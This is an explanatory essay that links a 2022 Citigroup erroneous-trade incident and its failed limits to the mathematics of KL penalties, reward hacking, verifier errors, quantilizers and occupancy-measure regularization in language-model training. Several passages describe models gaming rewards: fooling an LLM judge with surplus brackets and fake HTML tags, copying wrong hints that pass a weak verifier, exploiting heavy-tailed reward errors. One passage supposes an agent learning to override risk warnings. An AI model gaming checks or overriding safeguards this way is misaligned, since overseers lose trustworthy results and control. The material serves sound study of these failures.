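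On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The firm had both soft and hard limits, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) explain how this happened. The two British regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

The trader wanted to offset part of the firm's exposure from a client's trade. A spreadsheet tool for building such orders was down, so the trader typed the order directly into the order management system. One field was for a value in dollars and another for a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, and the entry created a basket of 349 orders in 13 countries.

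A field on the same screen normally showed the basket's value, calculated from the previous day's closing price. The outside price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader checked only this one.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Hard limits had triggered 65 of the warnings, and soft limits had triggered the rest. One soft limit applied to any basket whose total value, or "wave notional", was more than $100 million. Its warning should have shown that value, but no price was available, so it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see it. The pop-up offered two choices, "Cancel all" and "Override soft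 warnings", and the trader clicked the second without reading the whole list.

The hard limits applied to each order separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, and removed 58 orders. A second pop-up then showed that the remaining 291 were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits on single orders | 58 | $248 billion |
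| Stopped on entry to the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the whole day, so it sold only $1.4 billion in 14 minutes. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 percent below its previous close. At 09:07 the trader looked at a risk report, saw a large and growing position in the wrong direction, and found the mistake. The trader cancelled the orders at 09:10, and the firm lost $48 million.

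One of the controls that suspended orders compared each share's current price with its price when the order arrived. The firm originally set the limit on the difference at 5 percent. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised it to 15 percent, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. At 15 percent, the control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion. Both regulators concluded that a 5 percent limit would have reduced the amount sold, and the firm restored that limit within days.

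### Faults in the limits and lapses of attention

The most important fault was that the London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, so 291 orders of just under $2 billion each could add up to about $582 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a basket limit in May 2013, which was $4 billion by 2022. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order in the basket. Citigroup added one in London eleven days after the incident.

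The gap between the layers was also too wide. The soft limit for a single order was $50 million and the hard limit was $2 billion, so only the trader's judgement could stop an order between the two. The firm later cut the hard limit to $250 million.

The hard limits also had a poor fallback action. They removed the orders that were too large and let the others proceed, which left a basket that nobody had requested. Without some of its largest orders, that basket wouldn't have tracked the index properly even at the right size. The New York limit cancelled the whole basket instead.

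The missing price caused two problems. The basket warning failed open, because the trader could override it even though the software could not calculate the value. The −1 was more dangerous because it produced a number that looked right, and an automated agent checking the same field would have accepted it too.

A stated limit is easier to check than a coefficient, but it keeps its owners accountable only if someone checks it. The change in the price-move limit from 5 to 15 percent was visible, yet it stayed in place for two years. The PRA also found that between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another of the firm's systems changed a limit on the size of quotes about 985 times without the required approval, including 31 increases.

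The warnings failed because they depended on human attention. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed a pop-up that described a real problem with an order, and said traders saw that pop-up often. Internal auditors had reported three months earlier that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft limits were appropriate. On the day of the $444 billion order, the team that normally watched the trading system was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

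An automated agent could read all 711 warnings without getting tired after 18, and could compare the $196 billion in the second pop-up with the $58 million in its instructions. It would still need limits that work. According to the PRA, Citigroup's system sent an exchange more than a million orders in May 2021, at about 600 per second, after a software bug had disabled a control against duplicate orders. The control had been off for four months, and the firm's monitoring staff saw no alert because the alert depended on that control.

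Training could also give an agent an incentive to override warnings. If it earns reward for completed orders and nothing for cancelled ones, an override increases its reward whenever the order then goes through. Overriding takes one click whether the basket is worth $101 million or $444 billion, so the penalty doesn't grow with the deviation. This is a prediction from how reinforcement learning works, not a finding by the regulators, since the Citigroup case involved no such agent. A designer can guard against this incentive by reducing the agent's reward for each override in proportion to how far the order exceeds the limit, and by leaving the largest overrides to a person who gains nothing from the order going through.

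## How far does a penalty keep a trained model near its reference policy?

The KL penalty that developers use in training language models is a soft limit. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is:

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ ρ)

As before, π is the policy in training and ρ is the reference policy. β replaces the λ used in the earlier formulas. If training always found the best possible π, this formula would determine exactly how far the model moves from ρ.

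### The ideal solution

Let R(y) be the reward for a response y. Multiply the reference probability of every response by exp(R(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the new probabilities add up to one:

π\*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Rearranging gives R(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β ln Z. When this expression replaces R(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave:

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

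The first term is the same for every π. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives the first, which has a reward of 0, with probability 0.99 and the second, which has a reward of 1, with probability 0.01.

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | New probability of the rare response | KL divergence from the reference |
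|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 nats |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.09 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 nats |

A model that always gave the rare response would be ln(100), or 4.61 nats, from the reference. At β = 0.1 the trained model is nearly that far away, and at β = 1 its distance is close to zero. As with the purchasing agent, the penalty weight alone doesn't determine the outcome. If the rare response earned a reward of 5 instead of 1, a model trained at β = 1 would give it 60 percent of the time.

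A developer can still bound the total movement. The model could stay at the reference and pay no penalty, so it never gains by paying more in penalty than it earns in extra reward. If the reward comes from an automatic check that awards 0 or 1, this gives:

KL(π ‖ ρ) ≤ (1 − starting pass rate) / β

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the bound holds throughout training if the model starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient of the objective. It also shows that the probability of any fixed set of bad responses can change by at most √(KL/2). Both bounds are loose. In the example at β = 1, they allow a change of 70 percentage points, while the ideal solution changes by 1.7. Once the KL divergence can reach 2 nats, the second bound no longer limits the change.

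### How far is too far?

A developer can't tell from the formula whether the movement is an improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

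The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers proposed this curve from runs with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The coefficients a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy.

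These curves don't give one safe distance for every method, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues also warn that a very small but well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour, which is one reason researchers consider other measures of distance.

In runs with different penalty weights, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its reference policy. A heavier penalty made the model settle closer to that policy, so stopping training sooner would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

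*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence.

How much movement is useful also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true gain when the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K:

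gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With plenty of data, an allowance of 2 nats permits a gain of at most 2σ, and an allowance of 8 nats permits at most 4σ. Raising the allowance beyond the logarithm of the amount of data does not increase the maximum gain and only lets the model exploit the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats.

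In the test, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs, and the trained proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The scaling law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed quality scores, so it is better suited to choosing an initial K than to providing a guarantee.

### Reasoning models without the penalty

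Many recent recipes for training models to reason set β to zero. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) connect this practice with the 2022 finding and with the fact that a penalty slows training. They report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. Qu and colleagues include a penalty in their stated objective but, following recent practice, train without one.

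These recipes mostly use verifiable rewards, where a program called a verifier compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs the model's code against tests. Such a check seems harder to fool than a reward model trained on human preferences, so limiting how far the model moves from its reference policy seems less necessary.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, object to the penalty for a different reason. They argue that because it pushes the model to match all of the reference's probabilities, it penalises the model for becoming more confident than the reference, even in a correct answer. They propose letting the model concentrate probability on fewer options freely, and pulling it back only after an error, towards the eight words or word fragments that are most likely under the reference at that point. On mathematics benchmarks, this improved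 accuracy on a single attempt by up to 6 percent over training with a KL penalty.

They chose eight after testing a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 mathematics problems with written solutions. The solution's next word or fragment was the model's first choice 83.8 percent of the time and among its top eight choices 97.5 percent of the time. They treat the 16 percent that were not the first choice as valid reasoning that a model fixed on its first choice would lose. This probably overstates the loss, because the first choice may be a different wording of the same correct step.

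NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping a small penalty. The team started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason coherently, and found that a penalty with β = 0.0001 kept training stable and the responses varied. Developers who drop the penalty say that models naturally move far from their starting point as they learn long chains of reasoning. The NVIDIA team replies that this applies mainly to models that haven't been fine-tuned.

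A penalty weight this small would have almost no effect in the ideal solution, since one extra unit of reward would multiply a response's odds by e^10,000. But the NVIDIA team saw the KL term grow until it could dominate training and shrink the model's updates. In practice, the penalty therefore seems to work through its effect on individual training steps, which the ideal solution leaves out.

### Resetting the reference

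To keep the model learning, the NVIDIA team periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. They did this when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving. They also cleared the record of past steps kept by the optimizer, the software that adjusts the model during training.

The first reset provides the clearest evidence for resets. Scores had become unstable near the end of the first run, and they started improving again after the reset, although the team had changed no other settings. Later resets coincided with other changes, including new training data, a penalty for responses that failed to end properly, and more samples per prompt. The final model's gains of 14.7 percent on mathematics and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles therefore reflect the whole training method and can't be attributed to resets alone.

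Resets also change what the penalty limits. Suppose each round of training reaches its ideal solution and then becomes the reference for the next. The first round multiplies every reference probability by exp(R/β), and the second multiplies the result by the same factor again. After k rounds:

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) × exp(R(y)/β) × … × exp(R(y)/β) = ρ(y) × exp(k × R(y)/β)

This is exactly the solution of a single round with β/k. In the two-response example at β = 1, the rare response rises from 1 percent to 2.7, 6.9, 16.9, 35.5 and 60 percent over five rounds, ending where one round at β = 0.2 would. No round moves the model more than 0.13 nats from that round's reference, but after all five it is 2.09 nats from the original reference. Qu and colleagues prove that with enough rounds the model reaches the highest available reward, as if there had been no penalty.

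If real training behaved this way, a developer could skip the resets and simply lower β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on a task of summarizing Reddit posts, with a gold reward model as the judge. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model at a range of penalty weights, and none matched the results with resets. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary:

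| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They attribute the difference to what happens within each round. Just after a reset, the reward rises quickly, and so does the size of its gradient, which measures how strongly the reward responds to small changes in the model's parameters. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the responses the model now gives, so the next round starts with a more reliable reward. The ideal solution leaves out this effect because it assumes a fixed reward and describes only the end of each round.

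### Penalizing sensitivity instead of distance

That explanation suggests penalizing the gradient directly. Gradient regularization replaces the KL term with a charge on its squared size:

average reward − γ × ‖gradient of average reward‖²

The designer chooses the weight γ. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often exploits a narrow peak in the proxy reward, such as an odd format that makes a judge accept a wrong answer. The gradient tends to be large there because a small change to the response would lose the reward. Penalising large gradients steers training towards broader peaks without requiring the model to stay near the reference. In their mathematics runs, the penalty raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

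The comparison covered general instructions, with win rates judged by another language model, and school mathematics problems. For mathematics, the reward came either from fixed rules or from a small language model that acted as judge and was given the correct answer.

| Training method | Instructions, 3-billion model: win rate | Mathematics, 1.5-billion model, rules: accuracy | Mathematics, 1.5-billion model, judge: accuracy |
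|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

When rules determined the reward, the KL penalty brought no benefit in these experiments, and it reduced a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 percent. When the reward came from a judge that the model could fool, training produced a useful model only with the penalty. Without it, models learned to raise the judge's scores by adding surplus brackets and made-up HTML tags. These results support dropping the penalty only when the reward is hard to exploit.

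Gradient regularization did best in all three columns, but the largest model had 3 billion parameters, and the theory behind the method assumes continuous actions rather than words. The paper on the method also acknowledges that a proxy can have a broad peak in the wrong place. In an extreme case described by Moya and colleagues, a verifier accepts every response, so the gradient is zero everywhere and the regularization has no effect, however many of the responses are wrong.

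### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier can accept a wrong answer, for instance when code passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. The ideal solution shows what a KL penalty does about such errors. Two responses with the same reward get the same factor exp(R/β), so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. Suppose the reference gives a wrong answer that the verifier rejects 90 percent of the time, a correct answer 8 percent of the time, and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 2 percent of the time:

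| Policy | Rejected | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 8% | 2% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 76.8% | 18.6% | 4.6% | 20% |
| β = 0.2 | 5.7% | 75.4% | 18.9% | 20% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.04% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 20% |

Lowering the penalty weight β makes accepted answers more common, both correct ones and hacks (wrong answers that pass the check). But on any given prompt, hacks make up the same share of accepted answers as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) therefore describes the ideal solution as a filter. The share across all prompts can still change, because training raises acceptance more on some prompts than on others.

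Li and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training behaves like this filter. They used 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers each, and a model small enough to compute the probability of every answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared the same one, so the verifier's error rate was the same in every run.

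Hacks initially made up about 12.8 percent of accepted answers. This share fell to 2.5 percent when each problem accepted a different wrong answer, with true accuracy at 97.4 percent. When all problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16 percent and true accuracy was 84 percent. The results differed because all problems use the same model parameters. Training on a problem that accepts a particular wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer on every problem, while training on problems that reject it makes the model less likely to. The difference disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

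Hacking ended at an average of 16 percent across ten runs, but individual runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent. The median was 11 percent, below the starting share. With a learning rate three times as high, all ten runs ended well above the starting share. At every learning rate for which training converged, hacking increased with the number of problems that shared an error, but whether it ended above the starting share depended on the learning rate.

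Moya and colleagues found a much larger departure in a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it passed the check. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent wrong answers that passed the check and 40 percent rejected answers. If the model had matched that mixture and training had only filtered out rejected answers, about half its accepted answers would have stayed correct. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

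A KL penalty limits how far a trained model can shift from its reference policy, but not in which direction. It keeps the probability of a hack near the reference's, which helps only if the reference rarely hacks and the penalty is heavy enough to make the bound meaningful. NVIDIA's recipe sets the penalty coefficient β to 0.0001, so the bound for a model that starts with a 10 percent pass rate is 9,000 nats, which is too loose to constrain the model much. The reference may also only imitate the conduct its designers wanted.

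Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit on any method that uses only the verifier's scores. If the labels on the accepted answers were swapped, so that correct answers became hacks and hacks became correct, the verifier would give the same scores, and the model would get the same updates from the reward and the penalty. An update that makes hacks rarer under the original labels would therefore make correct answers rarer under the swapped ones, so no such method can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. This limit applies to both the KL penalty and gradient regularization, though either may still work on a particular task, as Ackermann and colleagues' results show.

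Avoiding this limit requires information from outside the verifier. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust each training step. Accuracy reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them. When audits are limited, Li and colleagues recommend looking first for errors that the model repeats across many prompts. In their multiplication task, the model's final accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points between two corrections to the verifier that removed the same number of errors.

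A reference policy can also help supply information that the proxy reward lacks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes collecting preferences between the trained agent's behaviour and the reference policy's, then using them to correct the proxy. The agent does not have to stay near the reference, so even a mediocre reference can be useful if it avoids the behaviour that the proxy wrongly rewards.

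## Which measure of distance limits the harm?

A KL penalty limits how far training can move a model, but other measures of distance limit some kinds of harm much more tightly. To compare them, suppose the reference policy takes a disastrous action once in a million decisions and the proxy reward favors that action. An optimizer will then make that action as likely as the limit allows.

Designers have three common alternatives to KL divergence. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. Chi-squared divergence adds up the squared changes in probability, each divided by the reference's own probability:

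χ²(π ‖ ρ) = Σ (π(a) − ρ(a))² / ρ(a)

A ratio cap of M requires π(a) ≤ M × ρ(a) for every action.

The optimizer uses the least KL or chi-squared budget if it scales down all other actions in proportion. Only two probabilities then matter, x for the disaster and 1 − x for everything else. With a KL budget of 1 nat, the highest possible x solves:

x × ln(x / 0.000001) + (1 − x) × ln((1 − x) / 0.999999) = 1

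The solution is about 0.095, where the first term is 1.09 and the second is −0.09. With a chi-squared budget of 1, (x − 0.000001)² / 0.000001 is about 1, so x is about 0.001. The last column repeats the calculation for a disaster that the reference causes once in a billion decisions:

| Measure | Budget | Highest probability, one-in-a-million disaster | Highest probability, one-in-a-billion disaster |
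|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| KL divergence | 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Ratio cap | 10 | 0.001% | 0.000001% |

A limit on total variation does not account for how rare the disaster was under the reference. A limit on KL divergence does, but only logarithmically, so a reference that is a thousand times safer lowers the maximum probability of disaster by little more than a third.

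These budgets are not in common units, and a KL budget of 1 is not equivalent to a chi-squared budget of 1. A fairer comparison gives each measure just enough budget for the same useful change. Suppose the reference splits its orders evenly between two suppliers and the designer wants to let the agent send 75 percent to the better one:

| Measure | Budget needed for the useful change | Disaster probability that this budget allows |
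|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.25 | 25% |
| KL divergence | 0.13 nats | 1.5% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.25 | 0.05% |
| Ratio cap | 1.5 | 0.00015% |

The order is the same, and the ratio cap is again by far the strictest.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the best-known design with a ratio cap. In Carey's formal definition, the agent ranks actions by proxy score and goes down the list until their reference probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. Each action before that point gets its reference probability divided by q, the action at that point gets the remaining probability, and all lower-ranked actions get zero.

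Here is an example with q = 0.1, where the proxy reward is the discount and the hidden cost covers whatever the discount leaves out:

| Discount | Buyers' probability | Quantilizer's probability | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 20% | 50 |
| 20% | 5% | 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 33% | 30% | 1 |
| 5% | 60% | 0% | 1 |

The average hidden cost per order is 2.13 for the human buyers, 12.3 for the quantilizer and 50 for an agent that always takes the biggest discount.

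The general guarantee takes two steps to prove. Let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability of an action and D(a) the reference's. Above the boundary, Q(a) equals D(a)/q by definition. The actions from the boundary upward have a total reference probability of at least q, so the boundary action's leftover share can't exceed D(a)/q either. Every action therefore satisfies Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If no hidden cost c(a) is negative, then:

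average cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) × c(a) / q = reference's average cost / q

In the example the ceiling is 21.3. The quantilizer also gets the highest proxy score possible under a ratio cap of 1/q, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows before using any others. No other strategy with that score has a lower worst-case harm, since all of the hidden harm might come from the action whose probability a strategy has raised by the largest factor.

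A ratio cap also limits KL divergence, but the reverse doesn't hold. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats, from its reference policy. If the reference takes a disastrous action one time in a million, the quantilizer takes it at most 0.01 percent of the time. Another policy with the same KL divergence of 4.6 nats could take it 38 percent of the time.

### Objections to quantilizers

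The proof assumes that hidden effects are never good. Carey extends it to hidden benefits up to some ceiling c, and the guaranteed limit on the average loss becomes:

k/q + (1/q − 1) × c

Here k is the reference's average hidden loss. With k = 2 and q = 0.1, allowing hidden benefits of up to 5 raises the limit from 20 to 65. This is because gains may offset large losses in the reference's average, and the quantilizer could select the actions that cause those losses without the ones that bring the gains.

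Butterfly effects make this a serious problem. Choosing one supplier over another changes which trucks are on the road, who meets whom, and eventually almost anything, for better or worse. There is then no useful ceiling c, and Carey proves that only exact imitation of the reference preserves any guarantee. But this is a worst-case result. An agent that ranks suppliers by discount isn't selecting for remote consequences, so there is no particular reason to expect its choices to make them worse on average.

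A quantilizer also needs a safe reference distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where one would come from. The paper warns that lowering the fraction q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. Suppose the highest-scoring action is disastrous and the reference distribution selects it once in a thousand decisions. The quantilizer takes it 1 percent of the time at q = 0.1, 10 percent at q = 0.01, and every time at q = 0.001, while the proxy score keeps rising. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how a quantilizing agent could set its threshold without a designer.

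Researchers also disagree about whether a quantilizer would remain a quantilizer. MIRI argues that it would avoid handing its decisions to a full optimizer if such delegation is bizarre under the reference distribution. *Embedded Agency* replies that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI's argument depends on the reference distribution, and delegation wouldn't be bizarre under one based on a purchasing department that already uses optimization software.

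Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If an agent picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference. The guarantee holds for the whole sequence only if the agent quantilizes over complete policies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

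Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. A driving task rewarded being far to the right, so an agent trained to maximize this reward stayed on a hill and never drove to the finish. A hopping task rewarded leaning forward, and the agent fell over. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than these agents by the true reward on all three tasks.

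Plain imitation was harder to beat. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed it at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving and at pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Scarce data may partly explain the worse results, since the top tenth of 380 recorded pinball games leaves only 38 to learn from.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

A limit on KL divergence can fail even when the allowed distance is almost zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into true quality V and an error X, and shows that the limit's effect depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme errors.

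A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Very large values are then rare, but not rare enough to make them expensive under KL divergence. To exploit this, an agent can choose a high threshold t and produce responses with a proxy reward above t with probability 10/t. If the average was zero before, it is now about 10 or more. The KL cost is roughly:

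(10/t) × ln( (10/t) / reference probability of exceeding t )

Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks toward zero as the agent aims for rarer and larger errors. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where it does so with probability e^(−t):

| Threshold t | How often the agent exceeds it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail | Chi-squared cost, heavy tail |
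|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats | 100,000,000 |

The same construction works for a gain of any size. If true quality is not itself heavy-tailed, it stays close to the reference's level however high the proxy reward rises, because the agent behaves almost exactly like the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

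The trick requires a large chi-squared divergence in this example, but not for every heavy tail. If the proxy reward exceeded t with probability 1/t^1.5, it would have a finite average but infinite variance, and the trick would require a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1 at a threshold of a million. A chi-squared budget limits the average gain when the variance is finite, while a ratio cap needs only a finite average to do so.

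Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the designer can bring the best policy under a KL penalty to any level of quality by lowering the penalty weight.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal on 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which suggests light tails. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or word fragments) were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one they found 1 percent of the time would diverge from the reference policy by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible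 sequences, so extreme scores may still exist.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training under an ordinary penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence than to find a policy with almost no divergence. A bounded reward, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, rules out catastrophic Goodhart. But bounding the reward can be harmful. A trading agent with a cap on its recorded profits and losses would have no reason to avoid even ruinous losses beyond the cap.

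Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall as the proxy score rose. Light tails don't explain this, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality. They give the example of a score that is accurate for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones. Even if the errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores go mostly to middling responses whose errors happened to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

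### Comparing the situations an agent reaches

An agent that makes many decisions can also reach an unusual situation through actions that each look ordinary. Suppose a factory uses 9.5 boxes of parts a day on average, and its buyer orders 9 or 10 boxes each morning with equal probability. An agent that orders 9 boxes 60 percent of the time differs from the buyer by only 0.02 nats a day. After 100 days, the factory's stock is on average 10 boxes lower than it would be under the buyer, which is twice the standard deviation of the buyer's total orders.

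Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, usually with less weight on the distant future. They also replace KL divergence, which averages log-ratios, with chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratios themselves. If an action becomes a thousand times as likely as under the reference, its log-ratio is 6.9 but its ratio is 1,000, so chi-squared divergence penalizes it far more heavily.

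Their method comes with a guarantee based on r, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards in the situations that the reference policy reaches. Shift and scale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an error with variance 1 − r². When the agent changes which situations it reaches, the error's average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Subtracting that amount from the proxy gain leaves:

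true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantee that the true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the agent needs a divergence of 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.375, so the agent might be worse than the reference. The guarantee covers only agents that stay within situations the reference sometimes reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a comparable guarantee in general.

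Nobody can calculate the occupancy divergence directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to classify whether a given state and action came from the agent or the reference. They use its output to estimate the ratio between how often the agent and the reference produce that state and action. They alternate between improving the discriminator and training the agent on the proxy reward minus a penalty based on that ratio.

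They tested the method on five tasks. Besides the traffic and diabetes simulations, one task was to set lockdown levels in a pandemic with a proxy that ignored political costs. Another was to write text that a small reward model scored, with a larger model as the judge. In the simplest, a robot watered tomatoes but could earn proxy reward by standing where all the tomatoes appeared watered. The table gives median true rewards over five runs at the best penalty weight, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

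| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Text | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
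| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

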